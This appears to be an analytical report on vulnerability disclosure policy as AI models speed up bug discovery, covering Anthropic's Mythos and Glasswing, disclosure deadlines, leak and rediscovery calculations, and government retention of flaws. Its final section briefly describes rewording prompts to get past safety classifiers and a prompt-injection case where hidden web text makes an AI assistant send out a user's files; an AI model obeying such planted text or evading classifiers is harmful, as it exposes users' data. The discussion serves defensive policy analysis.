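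Anthropic's main reason is that it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for 90 days. Older disclosure rules were based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two finders would rarely come across the same bug. Models can now help write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

If attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, a long embargo mostly keeps defenders from learning about it. An administrator who knows about the Calread flaw, for example, can turn off the automatic reading of invitations. This is also why Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws than for minor ones, although attackers can do more harm with the serious ones. A firm date can also help a security engineer persuade a manager to postpone other work.

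Volunteers already struggling with the number of reports will feel the strain first. AI has made flaws much easier to find and report, but it hasn't made fixing them easier to the same degree. In iTnews' account of a debate among Linux developers, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, developer Greg Dahlman objected that shortening or dropping embargoes would leave this imbalance in place.

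Some repairs can't be hurried. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller, and fixing a flaw in an internet protocol may require several organisations to agree on a new specification. Anthropic says it will negotiate a timetable in such cases.

The old 90-day deadline was already too short for some projects. Some serious flaws that Anthropic reported have passed it without becoming public, and Anthropic is now giving the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws have outlasted a limit three times as long as the new one. Only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported had known patches by November, so it will probably face many more expired deadlines next year. It will then have to publish unpatched flaws or grant so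 many extensions that the deadline stops being effective.

A short deadline makes most sense when users can protect themselves without the patch, as they can with Calread. Without such a mitigation, early publication gives attackers a head start while administrators can do little. Anthropic's timetable depends on severity and on whether attackers are using the flaw, but a finder could reasonably also consider mitigations when deciding whether to extend the deadline.

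### How often two people find the same flaw

Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a particular flaw. The chance that it stays undiscovered for three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ ≈ 27%

With a 30-day deadline the chance is 10%, and with a 45-day deadline it is about 15%. The calculation assumes that the months are independent, so a flaw that has stayed hidden for two months is no harder to find in the third. Real flaws vary more than this. An easy one may be found within days, while a hard one may stay hidden for years until a stronger model comes out and several people find it in the same week.

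Studies of rediscovery from before the current AI tools found lower rates, though their estimates varied widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits for the research organisation RAND, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

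The table converts the annual figures to shorter periods by assuming a steady rate.

| Rate | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, upper figure | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 20% |
| Illustration, 10% a month | 10% | 15% | 27% | 72% |

The steady rate does not fit some software well. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws were found again by someone else within 90 days, which is not far below the figure in the illustration. The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. Exploit collectors prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas researchers who report bugs often look in the same popular places.

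No comparable measurement exists for AI-found flaws, but several Linux developers describe a sharp change. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026, and that most of the recent reports were correct. He was also seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, said in the same debate that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix.

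Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that if you found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Another developer, Jeremy Stanley, was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret.

These accounts suggest that 10% a month may be too low for the Linux kernel, which thousands of people examine with similar tools, but it may be much too high for Calread, which few people have heard of. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure, and the single count of duplicates from its OSS Scanner trial can't be turned into a monthly rate.

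Most people who find a flaw second are harmless, because they report it too. If one in ten were an attacker, the 27% in the illustration would fall to about 3%. Nobody knows the real proportion of attackers, because maintainers see only what honest finders report.

### Public fixes and the Dirty Frag embargo

A patch can show attackers where a flaw was, so they don't have to find it themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) warns that AI models are very good at turning a patch into a working exploit, which can appear within hours. Anthropic advises organisations to update anything exposed to the internet within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. It considers a two-week approval process for urgent patches a danger in itself and suggests deciding in advance who may skip it.

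Delaying the publication of full technical details offers only limited protection, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. The delay mainly hinders attackers who lack the skill, or a good enough AI model, to do this.

Another problem for open-source projects is that a fix can become public before anyone announces it. A recent example is Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws that together let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it.

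Researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the mailing list for Linux networking code. On 7 May, Kim sent the details and a working exploit to a private list for the groups that package Linux for users, under an embargo until 12 May. Also on 7 May, an outsider published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything with the packagers' agreement, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

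One of the two flaws still had no fix in the kernel, and Linux distributions had no updates ready. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still preparing theirs. Administrators could disable the affected parts of Linux in the meantime, but this also disabled a common method of protecting network traffic and a file-sharing system that some organisations use. By 11 May, Microsoft was seeing a few attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, a similar flaw from the previous week.

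SiCk, who published one of the exploits, explains in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that it was based on the public fix. At first it had looked as though somebody on the private list had leaked the report. Another researcher had remarked publicly that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail, and SiCk worked out the rest. SiCk had no contact with anyone on the private list and didn't know about the embargo. iTnews adds that SiCk used no AI to find the flaw.

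This is one person's account, and The Record didn't know who the third party was. But a fix was public before the exploit appeared, and SiCk's explanation doesn't require a leak. Replying on the same mailing list, the Linux developer Sam James (2026) thought it important to correct the story, partly because the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

An embargo that begins after the fix is public can't protect much. If Calread's volunteer had put the two new lines in the public code on 20 March, anyone could have read them during the 13 days before the announcement. Keeping the change private until the release is ready is safer, but this is difficult for open-source projects that test and review their code in public.

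Publishing a working exploit can also lead to attacks within days. Somebody published one for Copy Fail on 29 April, and by 1 May CISA had added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had just warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI tools uncover years of old flaws and many urgent updates arrive together.

### How the risk of a leak grows

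Every additional recipient is another place from which a finding can escape. Suppose each one has a 0.5% chance of leaking it before the patch, whether through a careless email, a dishonest employee or a break-in. If there are n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The second column of results shows what happens if the patch arrives sooner and each recipient's chance of leaking falls by half.

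| Recipients | Each has a 0.5% chance | Each has a 0.25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 22% | 12% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% |

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the information, a leak becomes more likely than not at 139 recipients. A faster patch lowers the risk considerably, but a leak is still much more likely with 200 recipients and the faster patch than with 50 recipients and the slower one.

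The formula assumes that every recipient is equally risky and that one leak has no effect on the chance of another, but neither assumption is quite true. If 200 hospitals stored the report with the same cloud service, and the only danger were a 0.5% chance of a break-in there, the chance of a leak would be 0.5% rather than 63%. But a break-in would also expose everything else the hospitals stored there. Recipients also differ a great deal in how well they protect information, so leaving out the ten least secure may reduce the risk more than leaving out ten at random.

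The 0.5% figure is invented, and it would be hard to measure because investigators often can't tell where an attacker learned of a flaw. A sender can still use the formula to compare choices. With 50 recipients and a 90-day wait, the two illustrations together give about a 43% chance that somebody leaks or rediscovers the flaw, assuming the two risks are independent. Telling only the maintainer reduces this to about 27%. Much of the remaining risk comes from the wait, and keeping the recipient list short doesn't remove that risk.

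Reports can leak even when every recipient follows the sharing rules. A Traffic Light Protocol label limits how far a recipient may share a report, but it doesn't prevent theft. In 2015, an attacker got into Mozilla's bug tracker with the password of a user who had special access. The user had used the same password on another website that attackers had broken into. Mozilla found that the attacker had seen reports of 53 severe flaws, ten of which were unpatched at the time, and believed that the attacker had used one against Firefox users.

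### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008, Microsoft has told security firms in its Active Protections Program (MAPP) about flaws in its products shortly before the public learns of them, so that the firms can prepare detection rules for their customers. In some cases it has also given them proof-of-concept code.

In the one proven leak, code for exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched appeared in public in March 2012. Microsoft had given its partners details of the flaw in advance under a strict non-disclosure agreement (Microsoft, 2012). After investigating, it concluded that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken the agreement, and removed the firm from its partner programme. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) adds that the company had strengthened its controls. Customers who had installed the patch were safe, so the leak mainly hurt people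 who were slow to update.

A more serious leak may have happened in 2025, but nobody has proved it. That May, a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at a hacking contest for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025), a Reuters report, describes what followed.

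| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The researcher demonstrates the flaw in Berlin |
| 24 June | Microsoft first notifies MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second notification |
| 7 July | Third notification; Microsoft sees the first attempts to exploit the flaw |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |

Attackers then compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, including two it called Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. The Chinese government denied involvement.

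Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, thought the most likely explanation was that a MAPP member had used the information to build the exploits. The dates support this, since the first attempts came before the patch and so can't have been based on it. But the attackers could have found the flaw independently, and Viettel, Microsoft and the Zero Day Initiative knew about it early too. The incomplete patch could also have helped attackers who joined in later.

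Microsoft responded by no longer giving several Chinese firms proof-of-concept code, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft wouldn't name the firms or say how far its investigation had got, so the restriction may be a precaution rather than a finding of guilt. It will probably make some honest security firms slower to protect their customers. Glasswing partners could make the same compromise by limiting who receives their exploits.

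### China's vulnerability reporting rules

Governments can sometimes obtain a finding without anyone leaking it. Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. This applies even if nobody is exploiting the flaw, whereas the European Union's reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already using.

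Few companies can release a patch within two days, so the ministry may hold a large collection of flaws that users can't yet fix. The Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced the reports from the ministry to other bodies, including some connected with China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft argued in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers using more zero-day flaws. The timing fits, but state hackers could also have found or bought more flaws that year.

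The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details of a flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who finds the Calread flaw can therefore tell the volunteer abroad, but can't privately warn a foreign hospital that uses Calread. Defenders in other countries may have to wait for publication to learn about a flaw that Chinese officials already know about.

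According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), a Microsoft spokesman said the new limits on MAPP apply wherever the law makes firms give vulnerability reports to the state, as it does in China. The two-day reporting duty covers a supplier's own products, so it may not have required a Chinese security firm to report a flaw in SharePoint. Officials could still have asked the firm for the information in other ways.

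Where a recipient operates matters to the sender of a finding, as well as where it has its headquarters. An American manufacturer that sells a product in China may have to report the product's flaws there. The sender can't avoid this if only the manufacturer can repair the flaw, but it can ask the manufacturer to have a mitigation ready before the two days run out.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

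An adversary who gains access to the model itself doesn't have to steal findings. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak at the AI training startup Mercor. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

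Bloomberg had seen documents and spoken to someone familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Nothing in these reports suggests that a Glasswing partner was responsible or that anyone obtained the partners' findings.

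David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. The leak calculation uses the same reasoning. Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. He gave no evidence for this, and the Discord group had an insider's help, which a foreign agency might have lacked.

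At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* cites an anonymous official who confirmed the objection. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes it to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own work.

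The Next Web's view that the Discord incident had made officials more anxious is plausible, but neither of the White House's reasons for opposing the expansion was specifically that members would leak findings. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that by 2 June Anthropic was adding 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding, for a total of about 200.

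The growth from 50 to 200 members matches the illustration in which the risk of a leak rises from 22% to 63%. The formula fits access to the model better than it fits findings, because every member can use the model but few receive a given finding. A thief with access to the model can look for new flaws until somebody notices, whereas a stolen finding is useful only until people install the patch. However, Anthropic can cut off access to a model on its own servers, while nobody can recall a leaked report.

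Keeping the group small can't work permanently. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, even a tiny risk per user would make some unauthorised access almost certain, so the model would need safeguards in addition to user vetting.

### False intelligence

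Adversaries can also submit false reports to the exchange. For example, attackers could tell a group of hospitals that an internet address belongs to a criminal gang when it is really a supplier's update server. Hospitals that automatically block reported addresses would stop receiving the supplier's patches, and the attackers would have more time to exploit a flaw they already knew about.

A false warning could lead administrators to switch off a security product, or investigators to suspect the wrong country. It could also carry malware. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group described how North Korean hackers had posed as vulnerability researchers, offered to work with real ones and sent them infected project files. Security researchers expect to receive exploit code from one another, so a dangerous file from an apparent colleague may not look suspicious.

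Deliberately deceptive reports can be hard to tell from ordinary bad ones. Torvalds called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were reporting the same AI-found bugs. An adversary could add plausible but false reports to such a backlog, delaying a genuine warning while maintainers spent time dismissing them.

Engineers can detect most fabricated reports of software flaws by trying to reproduce the flaw, running any attached code on an isolated computer. A false indicator is harder to detect because there may be nothing to reproduce. The recipient can look for a second source, but two sector centres that received the same tip from the same sender count as one source. It can also check each address against a list of servers it relies on before blocking it.

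Anonymous sharing makes these checks harder. A centre that hides its members' names must judge their reliability itself. A member's account is also valuable to an attacker because other members trust what comes from it. The risk is greatest when one contributor supplies most of the data, as a single platform did in the US government's automated sharing service in 2024. Anyone who had taken control of that platform could have sent false items to every participant that used the public collection.

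## Comparison with closed models of disclosure

When fewer people know about a flaw, it is less likely to leak, but fewer people can protect themselves from it. Companies, researchers and governments have settled on compromises that differ mainly in who knows about the flaw before there is a patch and what eventually makes it public.

### Six ways to handle a flaw

| Arrangement | Who knows before there is a patch | What makes the flaw public |
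|---|---|---|
| Confined to a programme | The members and the model's developer | Nothing, unless the developer decides to publish |
| Vendor's consent | The finder and the vendor | The vendor agrees |
| Members-only embargo list | The finder, the maintainer and everyone on the list | The agreed date, or a leak |
| Government retention | Officials, and whoever sold or gave them the flaw | Officials change their minds, or somebody else finds it |
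| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | The finder, the maintainer and sometimes firms that must prepare | A patch or the deadline |
| Immediate full publication | Everyone | The finder publishes at once |

If only the members of a programme were told about the Calread flaw, they could protect their own systems, but the volunteer who maintains the library would not know about it. The bank could instead publish everything on 1 March, but then the volunteer would find out at the same time as attackers.

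Project Glasswing began close to the confined arrangement. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic originally planned to share the partners' findings itself, which could have become a bottleneck as the findings multiplied. Since May 2026, partners have been free to keep a finding inside the programme or take it through ordinary coordinated disclosure. Glasswing therefore lies somewhere between the two, depending on what each partner chooses.

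Embargo lists give a head start to the organisations that can use it best, such as the groups that package Linux or the security firms that Microsoft warns early. Everyone else has to be ready to act at short notice. *Policy Pulse* advised organisations whose software is connected with a Glasswing partner's to plan for a wave of patches at times they don't control.

A disclosure deadline stops vendors from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, and vendors have resented such deadlines. In 2015 Google kept to a rigid 90-day limit and disclosed a vulnerability before Microsoft could patch it. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

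### OpenAI's consent-based policy

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, whether an AI system or another engineer found the flaw. OpenAI then writes privately to the vendor or maintainer, usually through the channel they prefer, and includes steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept where it can. It normally publishes only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed.

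The policy allows OpenAI to publish without consent if:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw;
- the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond;
- the vendor is unlikely to act, or hasn't acted with enough diligence;
- the law requires disclosure;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest.

OpenAI may also escalate a flaw beyond the vendor to CISA, or to a similar body in another country, without telling the public.

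OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes the lack of a fixed disclosure deadline as intentionally developer-friendly. The company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which would take longer to fix properly.

If OpenAI had found the Calread flaw and the volunteer had asked for six months because of illness, OpenAI could have agreed. That would have spared the volunteer a crisis, but the hospital would have unknowingly run the faulty library the whole time. If the volunteer had never replied, OpenAI could have published after two weeks or a year, since the policy doesn't say how long to wait for a reply.

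The last exception is so broad that consent isn't really a veto. In practice, OpenAI's policy is less predictable than Anthropic's deadlines. Anthropic gives maintainers a date by which a patch should be ready, but a maintainer who hears from OpenAI has to guess how long it will wait. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy and says nobody may rely on it. A vendor that wants to delay can make slow but visible progress, and OpenAI then has to decide whether that counts as diligence.

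### How the US government decides to keep a flaw

Governments sometimes find a security flaw and keep it secret so that their spies, soldiers or police can use it to break into other people's computers. The United States decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from 2010 but was itself secret until 2014, when officials had to deny that they had known in advance about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL.

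The journalist Kim Zetter explains the procedure in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that found the Calread flaw would send a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommend either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat would have one business day to notify the other agencies, which would have five days to say how each choice would affect their work. If they couldn't agree, a board would vote. Its members come from agencies that attack computers, agencies that defend them, and some, such as the NSA, that do both.

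If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again. The board can also choose a middle option, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

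The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing flaws, giving priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity unless there is an overriding reason to use the flaw. But some flaws never reach the review board, including those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement. According to Zetter, a seller needs such an agreement to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several buyers may already have, which are some of the most dangerous to leave unpatched.

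Few figures are public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which is only a few sentences long, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. The government has said in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that was still true in 2023, it kept at most four that year. Outsiders can't check this because the report omits the number kept. The report also says that the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 were patched.

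AI will probably make it less useful for governments to keep old software flaws secret. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how faster discovery could reduce the number of flaws available for government hacking. A flaw that would once have stayed hidden for seven years is less worth keeping secret if the software company's own AI is likely to find it next month. However, governments can use the same tools to find replacements, and CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* relays reports that the NSA is using Mythos. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser when the public first learned of the VEP. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to the VEP.

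The same government also asks companies to report flaws to Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the official promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies may hesitate to report unpatched flaws to a government that keeps some for its own use. Clear rules on which agencies can see the reports would help.

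### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that the finder is competent and that most of its findings are real.

| Arrangement | Speed of fixing | People who could leak | Who is left unwarned | Can outsiders check claims? | Burden on maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to a programme | Fast for members' own products, otherwise slow or never | Staff at every member with access | Everyone outside | No | None from findings they never receive |
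| Vendor's consent | Whatever the vendor chooses | Few | Users, until the vendor agrees | Only after publication | Low, because the pace is theirs |
| Members-only embargo list | Fast for members | Many | Users and firms not on the list | Members can | Medium, because they must coordinate |
| Government retention | No fix until officials disclose it or somebody else finds it | Officials and sellers | Everyone | No | None, then possibly an emergency |
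| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Usually faster than with consent alone | Few at first | Users, until the patch or deadline | Yes, afterwards | High if many deadlines coincide |
| Immediate full publication | Work starts at once, but so do attackers | Nothing is left to leak | People who don't follow security news | Yes, at once | Highest |

Closed arrangements are easier for maintainers partly because other people bear the consequences. A volunteer who never hears about the Calread flaw doesn't have to work on it, but the flaw remains. Immediate publication doesn't warn everyone either, because a clinic without security staff probably won't read the announcement.

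### What older studies found

Economists and information-systems researchers have tested some of these claims with real data, but all of it predates AI models that can find flaws by themselves.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, a disclosure coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, and the security site SecurityFocus to study whether public disclosure makes vendors patch sooner. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

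The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering evidence, made a simple plot of the group's data that suggests the opposite. Flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched for longer when they were disclosed publicly. Both results can be right. If finders report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, private reports will seem to get quicker fixes even though secrecy did nothing to speed them up. The estimate by Arora and colleagues accounts for severity, so it is the better guide to publicity's effect, but it can't account for every difference between publicly and privately disclosed flaws.

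Vendors have a reason to release patches slowly, because their customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the protected period before a vulnerability is published and a vendor who decides when to release the patch. The vendor usually releases it later than is best for society, so the planner can improve the outcome by shortening the protected period. The period can be shorter still if some users have a workaround, although users without one may then be worse off.

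Publicity also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

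In their LSE Business Review summary, the researchers warned against treating this as a victory for private reporting. Attackers usually abandon an attack once it stops working, so an earlier end suggests that publicity also made defenders act faster. That is plausible, but an alert records an attempt, not a successful break-in. A thousand attempts in the first week, before anyone has patched, could do far more damage than the same number two months later. Firms that run intrusion detection are also better defended than most. Mitra and Ransbotham noted that weaker and poorer parts of society may suffer more from these decisions.

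Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike while security staff are busy. This may be the most important result today, since security staff are now busy nearly all the time.

### What AI changes

The vendors in the older data could often have patched sooner if they had cared more, but many vendors now can't patch any faster. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, Microsoft engineers met in mid-May 2026 to discuss the bugs Mythos Preview had been finding in the company's products. The model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April alone, and a manager described the effort to catch up as "a mad dash". Publicity could push one of those bugs to the front of the queue, but the others would then wait longer. The 2010 estimate is therefore probably too optimistic for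 a vendor already working at full capacity.

Attackers also need less time to develop exploits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to write, and that researchers have produced them in hours with AI models older than Mythos. Immediate publication is more dangerous than it was in 2015, because defenders may have only a few hours to respond.

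Secrecy has also become less reliable. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring its use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

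A rough calculation shows how these changes pull against each other. For a flaw that has no patch yet, let

- a be the chance that attackers exploit it during the next 90 days if it stays secret;
- b be the chance that they exploit it if somebody publishes it;
- m be the share of users who hear about it and can protect themselves without a patch.

If attackers reach every unprotected user, the average share of users harmed is a with secrecy and b × (1 − m) with publication. Publication is better when:

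b × (1 − m) < a

In the example of 200 hospitals, 80 could apply a mitigation, so m is 40%. Suppose full publication makes an attack 90% likely, and a bare warning to turn off one feature makes it 30% likely because attackers still have to find the flaw.

| | Share harmed if attackers have a 3% chance of finding the flaw themselves | Share harmed if they have a 27% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3% | 27% |
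| Warning without details | 18% | 18% |
| Full publication | 54% | 54% |

Secrecy is best if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw by themselves. Once they have a 27% chance of finding it, a warning without details is better than secrecy, but full publication is still the worst choice. All the inputs are invented, and the 30% figure would rise if attackers had a model that could find the flaw from the library's name. Still, faster discovery by attackers justifies early warnings more than it justifies full publication.

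### The case for closed handling

Microsoft's SharePoint backlog is a good argument for keeping unpatched flaws private. After the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, it would have been reckless to publish another 231 flaws before Microsoft could patch them.

But this argument supports hiding only the technical details. A customer who knew that SharePoint had a large number of serious unpatched bugs might have taken its server off the public internet until the summer. Readers learned the figures from journalists who had seen a recording of the meeting. Attackers could also have learned from the figures where to look, but they were already looking at SharePoint.

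Partners may also be franker when they expect confidentiality. The most useful detail in a bank's report could be an embarrassing one, such as that a scanner flagged the flaw two years earlier and somebody closed the ticket. If the bank's lawyers expect publication, they will probably remove that detail, and other banks that handle warnings the same way won't learn from it. The partners' original request for confidentiality suggests that this concern is real.

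Hiding the source can address the concern that partners will be less frank without secrecy. An ISAC can pass on the lesson about the closed ticket without naming the bank, as long as the group is large enough that members can't work out which bank it was. How much frankness depends on secrecy is unknown. Comparing partners' reports from before and after May 2026 would give some idea, but outsiders don't have the reports.

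Fear of being targeted justifies delaying disclosure, but not permanent secrecy. A bank with an unpatched flaw has good reason to say nothing until the flaw is fixed, which sometimes takes a long time. Once the bank has installed the patch, a criminal who reads about the flaw gains little against that bank, while other banks may still need the information.

### The case for openness

People outside a closed programme bear risks they had no part in choosing. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, Schneier (2026) objects that a private company was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first. If the company misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, patients suffer the consequences. CEPA likewise describes Anthropic as behaving like a regulator, perhaps without wanting to, because it sets the terms of disclosure and access.

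Schneier and Lie also thought a group of about 50 large companies was poorly suited to finding some flaws. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controllers and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could compensate for that weakness, so Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists in those fields to have access as well.

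A reader of Schneier's blog replied that the essay ignored the risks of wider access, and asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students. The objection is fair, but it applies more to sharing the model than to sharing findings. Anthropic has since given access to power, water and health care organisations, which partly addresses the essay's original complaint.

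Schneier also complains that outsiders can't check what Anthropic tells them. In April he and Lie wrote that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings for 89% of 198 findings, but had not said how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. In June, Schneier added that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy".

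Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. One commenter objected that nobody could say so without the data Anthropic was withholding. Schneier did have some evidence, because the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But a flaw is easier to find when you already know it exists, so AISLE's result doesn't settle which model is better at searching unfamiliar code.

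Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for researchers. None of these would reveal where a particular flaw is, so Anthropic's usual defence, that details would put users at risk, has little to do with them. That defence is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but a developer could keep every finding secret until the patch and still let an auditor count the false alarms.

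Anthropic's dashboard and ledger partly address this for open-source findings. The partners' totals have no public ledger to support them, so Schneier's criticism still applies to them.

### Weaknesses that cannot be fully patched

Coordinated disclosure works because most software flaws can eventually be fixed. After the Calread patch is out and users have had time to install it, publishing the details does little harm. Some weaknesses in AI models never become this safe to publish, because a slightly different wording may still work after a developer blocks one safeguard bypass.

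Even a very good defence can leave a gap. Suppose a classifier blocks a bypass 99% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The developer might notice an attacker's failed attempts and ban the account before one succeeds. If the model's weights are public, nobody is monitoring these attempts, and the attacker can also remove the classifier.

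The best way to handle such a weakness depends on who can act on a warning. For example, hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant send out its user's files. The user can protect those files by not letting the assistant open them while it browses. This makes m fairly high in the earlier calculation, so an early public warning makes sense even if a complete fix is unlikely.

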